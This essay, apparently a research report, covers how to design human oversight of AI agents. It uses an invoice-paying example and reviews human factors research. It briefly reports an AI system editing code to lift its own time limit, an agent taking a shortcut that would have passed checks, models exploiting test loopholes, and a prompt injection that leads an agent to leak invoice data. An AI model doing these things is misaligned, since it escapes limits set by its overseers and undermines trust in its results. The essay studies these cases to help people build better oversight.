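# Designing Human Oversight for General-Purpose AI Systems

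## What human oversight of a general-purpose system involves

Human oversight of AI means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene to reduce harm. The practice is older than the current generation of AI. Pilots watch autopilots, and radiologists check software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. These are examples of narrow automation, where each system performs one defined function and its designers can specify in advance what counts as a correct result.

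*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform many kinds of task. The same system may summarise a contract and write software, and its makers need not have foreseen either use. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines it as a system that builds on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act also separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The term "overseer" avoids the ambiguity of "operator", which covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors in the Act but means the person at the controls in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

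Many general-purpose systems now work as agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This definition excludes programs that only complete lines of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act. People have less time to step in when an agent makes a mistake, because a wrong action may do damage at once, while a chatbot's wrong answer does none until somebody relies on it. The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but according to the European Commission, its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

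### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department tells an agent to settle the month's 200 supplier invoices. The agent reads the department's email, matches invoices to purchase orders, edits the ledger, writes to suppliers when a detail is missing, and pays them from the company's bank account.

On the 3rd, a packaging supplier sends an invoice for €6,200. On the 12th, the supplier notices that the invoice has an old tax number, so it sends a corrected one with a new invoice number and explains in the email that it replaces the first. The agent treats the corrected invoice as a separate bill and pays both.

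The second payment looks normal. The invoice numbers differ, so the ledger's duplicate check doesn't flag it. The purchase order covers repeated deliveries, so a second charge against it doesn't stand out. The money goes to a real supplier at the correct account, and the ledger balances. The payment is a silent error, which is a mistake that no failed test, warning or visible malfunction reveals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists unauthorised financial transactions among the harms agents can cause. The second payment is harder to spot than those because the agent had permission to pay invoices.

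Silent errors also occur in real work. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent would have passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result. The lead researcher described a similar hazard. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, while the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

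### The gap between goal, plan and execution

Passi and Singh trace such failures to the way an agent works. A user states a goal in ordinary language. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and a layer of software tools carries them out, often with revisions along the way. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between what the user asks for and what the agent does. Each translation, from goal to plan and from plan to execution, can introduce a failure.

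The clerk's goal was to pay every debt once. The agent's plan was to pay every invoice that had no payment recorded against its number. For 199 of the 200 invoices, the goal and the plan led to the same result. The agent then executed the plan exactly, so an overseer who checked only whether it had done so would find no fault. If the plan had instead included a step to set aside replaced invoices, and the agent had skipped the covering email, the company would have lost the same €6,200, but comparing the plan with the record of the run would have exposed the error.

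The gap is wide because users of an agent delegate more than action. A clerk who sets up a standing payment at a bank fixes the payee, the amount and the date, and the bank's computer carries out the transfer. With an agent, as Passi and Singh put it, users also delegate discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. Human factors researchers have long graded such delegation by levels of automation. Discretion can extend to the limits that the user set. Passi and Singh cite tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

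In narrow domains, designers can often rule out bad outcomes in advance. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for human supervision but stay safe because engineers have formalised every relevant situation and built in the limits. They argue that designers cannot do this with existing methods when the scope of action is open. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar argument about testing. They note that agents are meant to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures beforehand, and somebody has to judge their conduct while they run. Fixed limits can still prevent some bad outcomes. A company can cap the size of any single payment, and the cap will hold whatever the agent plans, but it would not stop a second payment of an ordinary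 amount.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more fully, as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight in this sense requires people to monitor the system and intervene, is often distributed across an organisation, and is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

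"Deliberate" means that somebody assigns the role, trains the person who fills it and gives that person a place in the organisation. Much current use of agents does not meet this standard. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents ask users for approval during a task, which makes the users overseers by default while they are still trying to get the job done. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects it. On their definition, though, the accounts clerk is an overseer because the company has given her that duty and prepared her for it, not merely because she receives approval prompts. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, treats training, design and organisational conditions as things that enable oversight rather than as oversight itself.

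Oversight is distributed when several people watch different things. A clerk may check individual payments, while a developer looks for patterns over many months and a compliance officer checks that the company meets its legal duties. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for writing down who does what. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour and output with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening may mean correcting one output, halting the process, passing the case to somebody else or having the system retrained.

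Effectiveness is the most demanding criterion. If a clerk approves 200 payments but the same wrong payments would have gone out without her, her oversight was ineffective.

The definition refers to "a specific task", which a general-purpose system does not have until somebody gives it one. The provider cannot design the oversight of invoice payments for a product that may never be used to process invoices, so part of the design has to wait for the deployer, or even for the user who types the instruction. Researchers also define "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and use "oversight" mostly for detecting and remedying failures afterwards or for setting policy. Gaube and colleagues count both as oversight. This wider sense suits the invoice case, where the same clerk may stop one payment and recover another.

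### Three aims, from taking over to doing better together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the bank's website rejects the agent's login after 120 payments, the clerk has to finish the remaining 80, and to do that safely she must know which invoices the agent has already paid. Handover does not help with the reissued invoice, because the agent never stops.

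Detecting errors is more demanding for the clerk, who must notice inadequate behaviour in a system that appears to be working and then decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether she can recognise it and whether the available interventions work. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. Her performance is measured by her detection rate, which is the share of actual errors she catches, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects. Both rates are needed because a clerk who blocked every payment would catch every error but also reject every correct payment. Given the same evidence, a more suspicious clerk has higher rates of both detection and false alarms. Better cues, or more skill in reading them, let her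 catch more errors without blocking more correct payments.

The third aim is synergy, in which the person and the system together outperform either of them alone. This requires what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means overriding the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones in place. When errors are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters a great deal. Suppose the agent alone would handle 4 of the 200 invoices wrongly, and the clerk working by hand would handle 6 wrongly. Overseeing the agent, she catches 3 of its 4 errors, a detection rate of 75 per cent. If she also wrongly rejects 2 of the 196 correct payments, 3 invoices end up wrong, which is better than either would do alone. If she wrongly rejects 10, a false-alarm rate of only about 5 per cent, 11 end up wrong. The company would then have done better to use either the agent or the clerk alone, at least if a blocked payment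 costs as much as a mistaken one.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can weaken human oversight. For example, a clerk might read a supplier's email suggesting that an invoice is not new, see that the AI agent has marked it as new, and conclude that the agent must have already taken the email into account.

### Four conditions for stopping the second payment

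Passi and Singh set out four conditions for human oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They draw on earlier research for this conceptual framework and illustrate it with their fieldwork, but they do not measure whether overseers who have all four catch more errors. The framework is useful because it turns a vague demand for a "human in the loop" into questions about a particular case.

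Knowledge covers what the system can do, how it works and how it tends to fail. To stop the second payment, the clerk would have to know that the agent tells invoices apart by their numbers and that suppliers sometimes reissue an invoice under a new number. Accounts staff commonly know that suppliers do this, but she is unlikely to find out how the agent identifies invoices from its manual, because the provider sells the product for every kind of office work. The company would have to find this out by testing the agent on unusual invoices before giving it access to the bank account.

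Observation requires more than seeing the final output. Passi and Singh want overseers to see the agent's intermediate steps, its assumptions and the information it retrieved. In a list of 200 completed payments, the clerk would see two plausible entries, perhaps several pages apart. She needs to see the two invoices side by side, with the same supplier, order and amount, and the covering email next to them. Gaube and colleagues split this requirement into three: the information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. An email buried in a long log meets only the first of these requirements. The third is not met if the clerk notices the word "replaces" but thinks it refers only to the paperwork.

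Control, in Passi and Singh's sense, is the power to direct how the agent works by limiting its tools and data, requiring confirmation of certain actions and forbidding others. The clerk could let the agent prepare payments but not release them, or instruct it to hold any payment that matches an earlier one from the same month in supplier, order and amount. That rule would have caught the duplicate, but it would also hold up payments to every supplier that makes identical deliveries each week. She would have thought of the rule only if she already had the knowledge described above.

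Intervention means pausing, redirecting, correcting or reversing the agent's work before errors compound. A bank transfer sets a hard deadline, since the company cannot simply take the money back once it has gone. The process must therefore include a delay between the agent preparing the second payment and the bank executing it, and the clerk must have the time and authority to use that delay while a supplier waits for its money.

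Intervention depends on the other three conditions: knowledge, observation and control. A clerk who can pause the system but cannot see the first invoice has no reason to pause it. Yet the builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed had put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, and less into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

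Passi and Singh's four conditions also leave out motive. Langer and colleagues name four factors: epistemic access (being able to find out what is going on), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two roughly cover Passi and Singh's conditions, and the other two concern the person. For example, a clerk may know about reissued invoices, see both documents and have the power to stop the payment, but still let it through because she will miss her target unless the month's accounts close by Friday.

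The accounts clerk also has more than one chance to act. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the run, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring its work and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' own employer, so the interviews are better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are. The clerk could set the rule about matching payments at the start. She could then read the plan and change "pay every unpaid invoice" to "pay every debt once, and ask me about replacements", or catch the duplicate payment while it waits for release. If she finds it only in the month-end review, the company has to ask the supplier for its €6,200 back.

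## What carries over from narrow automation and what does not

Most of what researchers know about how people monitor machines comes from control rooms, cockpits and clinics, where the machine has one job. What they know about the person, such as how long anyone can attend to a screen on which little happens, applies equally to a clerk who oversees an AI agent. The rest consists of design methods that depend on facts about the machine, such as a list of the ways it can fail, and nobody has those facts for a general-purpose system.

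### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may add to the human operator's problems instead of removing them. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them. The remaining duties are usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

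Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Skilled plant operators move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while unpractised ones overshoot and have to correct. The skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when a fault occurs and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once doesn't have that time, and neither does a clerk who must suddenly take over 80 unfinished payments.

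Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that automatic alarms must detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms stop working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

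A company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the result. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". As a partial remedy, she proposed that the computer use methods and work at a pace the operator can follow, even where this is less efficient.

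She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. Similarly, the agent's second payment of €6,200 was hidden because the ledger still balanced.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels for dividing a job between a person and a computer. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces it in a review of how people control automation, mostly in defence. At level 1 the person does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to carry out. The middle levels matter most for agents. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person early enough for them to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10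 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

The accounts department could run its agent at any of the three middle levels. The clerk could approve each payment, have a day to stop it, or read a list of payments at the end of the month. The scale doesn't help the company choose between them. Tsamados and colleagues point out that there is no proper guidance for applying it to a new setting, and that Sheridan himself later described it as a rudimentary way of thinking about machines and human roles.

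In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the work at which the machine helps. Their four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital might automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to the doctor, or do the reverse.

The invoice agent covers all four stages. It reads the email, matches the invoices, decides what to pay and pays it. It made its mistake in the second stage, when it classified the corrected invoice as a new bill. The clerk sees an approval prompt between the third and fourth stages, after the agent has turned its mistaken analysis into an ordinary-looking proposed payment.

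### Better routine work, worse recovery

More automation tends to improve performance while the machine works and to worsen it when the machine fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises with both the level and the stage.)

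Few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis compared rankings instead. Within each experiment, Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by results, counting two as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the two rankings agreed.

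The average tau was 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (nine experiments). Situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what state it is in, also fell as automation rose (−0.29). Workload fell too, but less consistently (−0.24). These figures measure how consistently results changed with automation, so designers cannot use them to estimate how many more errors to expect.

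The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information for people with automation that chooses actions for them, as AI agents do. In these experiments, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. A likely explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves stay better informed about the situation. However, the researchers picked out this comparison after seeing the data, and most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students.

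Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system set to different degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the operators' handling of faults, and it improved their situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

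Wickens and colleagues replied that the fault in the experiment was in a valve, which failed to close, and not in the procedure system, which kept working. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did follow the predicted trend. The point about the valve is convincing, and it matters for agents because the usual worry is that the agent itself is wrong. But evidence from real workplaces is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open there. Jamieson and Skraaning have also questioned whether models built on human information processing describe how operators behave in complex systems at all.

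### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers call it complacency when people relax their checks on a machine that has worked well for a long time. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) defines. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error occurs when a person adopts a wrong output without evaluating it critically.

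Rosbach and colleagues measured commission errors among 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates shown. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. A time limit on half of the images made the resulting errors larger but did not make these reversals more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

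Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Accuracy fell sharply on those 12. It fell less for the most experienced radiologists, but they also followed wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, places this result among the smaller or non-randomised studies that supply most of the evidence of harm. The experiment shows how people respond to bad advice, but because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, it does not show how often a deployed system would mislead them.

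Larger trials show that people and narrow systems can work well together. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked suspicious tissue, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

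The review's one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis had a different result. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92 per cent, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it. The trial shows that an accurate system doesn't automatically make its user accurate, though it is a single trial with an old model, and written cases are simpler than patients.

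Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall more widely in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content gave better results. Oversight consists largely of decisions to accept an output, reject it or look further. A company therefore has to demonstrate, for its own case, the synergy that Gaube and colleagues set as the highest aim of oversight.

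### Six assumptions of narrow design

Designers of narrow automation have good ways to support the person who watches it. Each of these methods relies on knowing something in advance about the machine's task.

| Assumption | In narrow automation | With open-ended tasks | What can take its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | An autopilot holds a course and altitude | Each instruction can create a new function | A separate oversight plan for each use |
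| Known failure modes | Engineers list the ways a valve can stick | New tasks bring failures that nobody has listed | Tests on unusual cases, and limits on the damage |
| Known correct answer | A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area was cancer | Several answers may be acceptable | Written criteria, and evidence that the overseer can check |
| Operating range | A driving system runs only on certain roads | The system accepts almost any request | Limits on the data and tools within reach |
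| Alarm thresholds | An alarm sounds above a set pressure | No single reading separates good work from bad | Checks on the effects of actions |
| Simulator practice | Pilots rehearse an engine failure | The next failure may resemble none in training | Practice in diagnosing unfamiliar problems |

Supervisory control, the standard model of how a person oversees a machine, has five steps: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the result. Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large models behind general-purpose systems, blur this sequence. These systems do more on their own but also need more human input, because people give them new instructions throughout the work and have to check the results. Narrow automation has a fixed function, whereas a general-purpose system's task can change from day to day. Suppose a clerk's agent pays invoices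 on Monday, and on Tuesday she asks it to dispute a bill with a supplier. An oversight plan written for payments would not cover what the agent may concede to the supplier. The company should withhold the tools for handling disputes until it has a plan for that task too.

**Known failure modes.** An overseer of a narrow system can learn a list of its faults and their symptoms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning they may succeed at difficult tasks and fail at ones that seem simpler. Success on 50 complicated invoices is therefore weak evidence that a system will handle an easy one. Testing helps less than it used to, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Tsamados and colleagues write that the same system can respond differently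 to similar inputs, so the overseer has no stable picture of normal behaviour for comparison.

When nobody can list the possible failures, the company can still limit the damage any failure does. Bainbridge advised installing a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, in plants where a fault develops within seconds. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built. A company can apply the same test to an agent before letting it make irreversible payments.

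**Known correct answer.** The clerk can find out from the supplier's email whether the company owes €6,200 once or twice, but no document can settle whether a letter to a late supplier is too harsh, because that question has no single correct answer. Detection and false-alarm rates both depend on a count of actual errors, so where competent people disagree about what counts as an error, the company must first decide whose judgement settles the matter. It can write down criteria beforehand, for instance that a letter must state the right dates and not threaten to end the contract. The overseer then checks those points and the evidence for them. This resembles the judgement of acceptability that Bainbridge described, except that the overseer has a standard to apply.

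**Operating range.** Carmakers specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system may work. Tsamados and colleagues discuss a proposal to extend the idea to AI in general by also specifying when a person must step in and who bears moral responsibility. They doubt that anyone can write such a specification for a complex setting, which has too many unknowns, but they observe that a simpler environment produces fewer surprises. A company can give an agent something like an operating range by letting it see only one ledger and pay only approved suppliers, though the agent then loses some of the generality for which the company bought it.

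**Alarm thresholds.** A pressure alarm works because engineers know which pressure is dangerous and can use records of past faults to decide how sensitive the alarm should be. An automatic check that performed like the clerk who caught 3 wrong invoices and rejected 10 correct ones would raise 13 alarms, 10 of them false. In a plant, engineers could adjust the threshold over years of similar operation, but an agent's next task may be different, and the old records would then be little help in setting the threshold.

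Bainbridge's discussion of human error suggests that it is better to check the effects of an agent's actions. She preferred this kind of check for human operators, except where operations must follow a set sequence, because it doesn't depend on knowing the operator's strategy. It also suits an agent whose plan nobody can predict. A rule that holds any payment above €5,000 works whether the agent's plan was sensible or foolish. It would have held the second payment of €6,200, but it would also have held the first, and the clerk would still have needed to see the two together.

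**Simulator practice.** Pilots and plant operators use simulators to rehearse emergencies they seldom meet at work. Bainbridge pointed out that even for narrow systems, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Her advice matters more for overseers of agents, because unfamiliar faults make up a larger part of their job. Tsamados and colleagues note that realistic rehearsal is also expensive, because a system with varied outputs needs many runs.

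Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because she expected them to stop trusting it. Her objection is relevant to seeded errors, which are known mistakes that some organisations insert to test their overseers.

### Whether general-purpose systems need a new kind of oversight

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay on agents in office work, applies Bainbridge's 1983 paper almost unchanged. In the essay's setting, agents do the work while a human operator monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong, which is very close to the arrangement Bainbridge described.

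The military record supports this view. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has fired on friendly forces and reported targets that did not exist. Tsamados and colleagues recount that an Army investigation found missing training standards, unclear procedures for autonomous operation and operators who commonly lost track of what was in the air. These problems arose without a foundation model, so the older research already gives organisations reason to expect similar trouble if they assign untrained people to oversee agents.

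Gaube and colleagues hold that the older research addressed similar issues but does not go far enough. Citing the human factors researcher Mica Endsley (2023), among others, they argue that the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI call for new forms of oversight. Tsamados and colleagues give more specific reasons. Foundation models process too much data, too fast, for a person to follow. They are poor at recognising tasks they cannot do. The more varied their behaviour, the harder it is to design a display that shows their state without overwhelming the overseer. People who hand over more of the work also feel less in control of the outcome and less morally responsible for it.

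Bainbridge would have recognized the first and last of these. She wrote about computers that outpaced their operators and about deskilled staff with boring but very responsible jobs. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The other two are more specific to general-purpose AI, because a conventional controller has a limited set of states to display and its designers can work out beforehand which tasks it cannot do.

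Tsamados and colleagues propose human-machine teaming as the alternative to supervision. In a team, the person and the system adjust their roles as they work, and control comes from their cooperation as well as from the person's power to stop the machine. Teaming has four requirements: a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, good two-way communication, commitment to announced actions, and conventions that develop through working together. An invoice agent designed this way would tell the clerk at the start that it treats every new invoice number as a new debt, and she could correct it before it paid anyone.

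The evidence for teaming is thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, which found that most took place in laboratories, with simulated missions and computer games, and that tests in real workplaces were severely lacking. Most studies were also short, although conventions take time to form. Teaming also depends on good communication, which requires the system to flag when it is uncertain or a task is beyond its competence. Tsamados and colleagues list systems' inability to do this among their reasons for giving up on supervision. An agent that does not recognise the corrected invoice as a difficult case will not refer it to the clerk, whether the company calls her a supervisor or a teammate.

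## Choosing which decisions a person should make

Since the agent will not always refer difficult cases to the clerk, the company has to decide in advance when she will step in. She can set the task and permissions before the run, approve the agent's plan, approve individual actions, watch the run and interrupt it, or audit the work afterwards. These options catch different errors, but she has only a few hours a day for all of them.

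### What a person can catch at each point

Before the run, the clerk can shape the work through what Passi and Singh call configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and guidance supplies context, such as the fact that suppliers sometimes reissue invoices. Either can prevent errors without taking any attention during the run, but only errors that somebody has foreseen. Boundaries also tend to widen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products, 16 of which let users set such boundaries. Users who click "always allow" to dismiss a prompt expand the agent's permissions, and Wang and colleagues found no principled mechanism for shrinking them again.

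Approving a plan can catch a wrong approach before it does damage. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions step by step, some could do both and some neither. In one task the plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, while about one in ten of those who could edit it did. But editing also spoiled good plans. In a task whose original plan was correct, success fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran by itself.

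An agent can make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. In another of the six tasks, the plan was correct but the agent often picked a travel itinerary that did not match the request. Only 6 per cent of participants who left everything to the agent got the right result, compared with 23 per cent of those who could correct its steps. Most of the second group still missed the error or failed to fix it.

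Approving single actions works best when the error is visible in the request, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the error is not visible. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history makes the action wrong. Approval prompts also miss omissions, such as an overlooked invoice, because they appear only when the agent tries to act.

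The clerk can watch the run and stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or has strayed from its plan, if she looks at the right moment. A well-chosen signal can help her notice a problem. For example, a biologist in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed used a simple graph to check an agent's analysis of fruit fly movement. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines for the two sides did not rise and fall in opposite phase, something had already gone wrong. The graph could not reveal subtler faults, such as labels shifted by one video frame.

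Without a signal to check, people don't know when to look. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had eight people supervise agents, and six said they were unsure when to check even though they could take over at any time. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that schedules pauses. In their simulated shopping task, the agent had a 0.875 probability of getting each of eight steps right, so it would finish without an error in only 34 per cent of runs (0.875⁸). An early error also spoils the steps that follow. Working backwards from the last step, the model calculates the expected time for checking, finding errors and redoing work, and places the pauses where the total is lowest.

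In a test with 48 people, the scheduled pauses cut the average completion time to 229 seconds, from 265 with a check only at the end. They saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and almost none when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. The model assumes that people recognise a wrong result when they see it, but people don't recognise silent errors. It also measures only time, so it gives no special weight to a payment that nobody can recover. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

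An audit can find problems that no prompt would have shown, such as a skipped invoice or a fault that recurs every month. But it comes too late to prevent the first loss, and it can be slow. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that produced a 7,230-word log while answering one geography question. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public artifacts of agent infrastructure and found that records of actions were far easier to inspect than the placement of checkpoints or the means of recovery. The review covered only public material, so it may have missed controls in some products. If a system only keeps a record, the user has to find and prove an error after it is too late to stop it.

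### Sorting actions by severity, reversibility and ease of checking

The company can sort the agent's actions to decide where to use the clerk's time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a delegated task. Three are enough for a first sort: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the effects, and how hard it is to verify the result.

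Reversibility is a good first criterion. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, calls it the most important one because it makes an error a recoverable loss. For each action, the company should ask who could undo it, how long they would have and what damage would remain. Even closely related actions can differ in reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible.

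The company should then consider the worst plausible result of a mistake, including a mistake repeated a hundred times. Finally, it should ask whether the clerk could tell a right action from a wrong one in the time she has, using evidence other than the agent's own account, since her approval would add little if she could not.

The answers determine who acts. The agent can take minor, reversible actions alone, with occasional audits. The clerk should approve serious or irreversible actions that she can check. If an action is serious and hard to check, the agent should only supply information and the clerk should decide and act herself. Where even that would be too dangerous, or the agent has no need for the action, the software should block it. In the accounts department, the result might look like this:

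| Action | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | How the clerk can check it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Small at first | Yes, until the company pays | Compare two documents | Agent acts, clerk audits a sample |
| Email a supplier | Moderate | No | Read the draft | Clerk approves |
| Pay an invoice | Up to the full amount | Rarely | Compare earlier invoices and emails | Clerk approves |
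| Change a supplier's bank details | Severe | Not after the next payment | Telephone the supplier | Clerk makes the change |
| Delete past ledger entries | Severe | Only from a backup | Hard to check | Software blocks it |

A change to bank details is easy to reverse in the software, but the email requesting it could have come from a fraudster. Ghanem therefore adds exposure to attackers as a criterion, along with time pressure. If a decision must be made faster than a person can review it, the company has to either let the agent act within preset limits or not automate the action. Ghanem presents the framework as a proposal and lets each organisation set its own thresholds for "high" and "low".

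In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web agents, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe" because the same click might run a search or release a payment. In these cases, another language model judges whether to ask the user.

A general-purpose agent will also attempt actions that nobody has classified in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes rules that first block forbidden actions, then permit those on a list of safe ones, and send everything else to a person. Coarse categories block harmless work, and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

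### Limits that the software enforces

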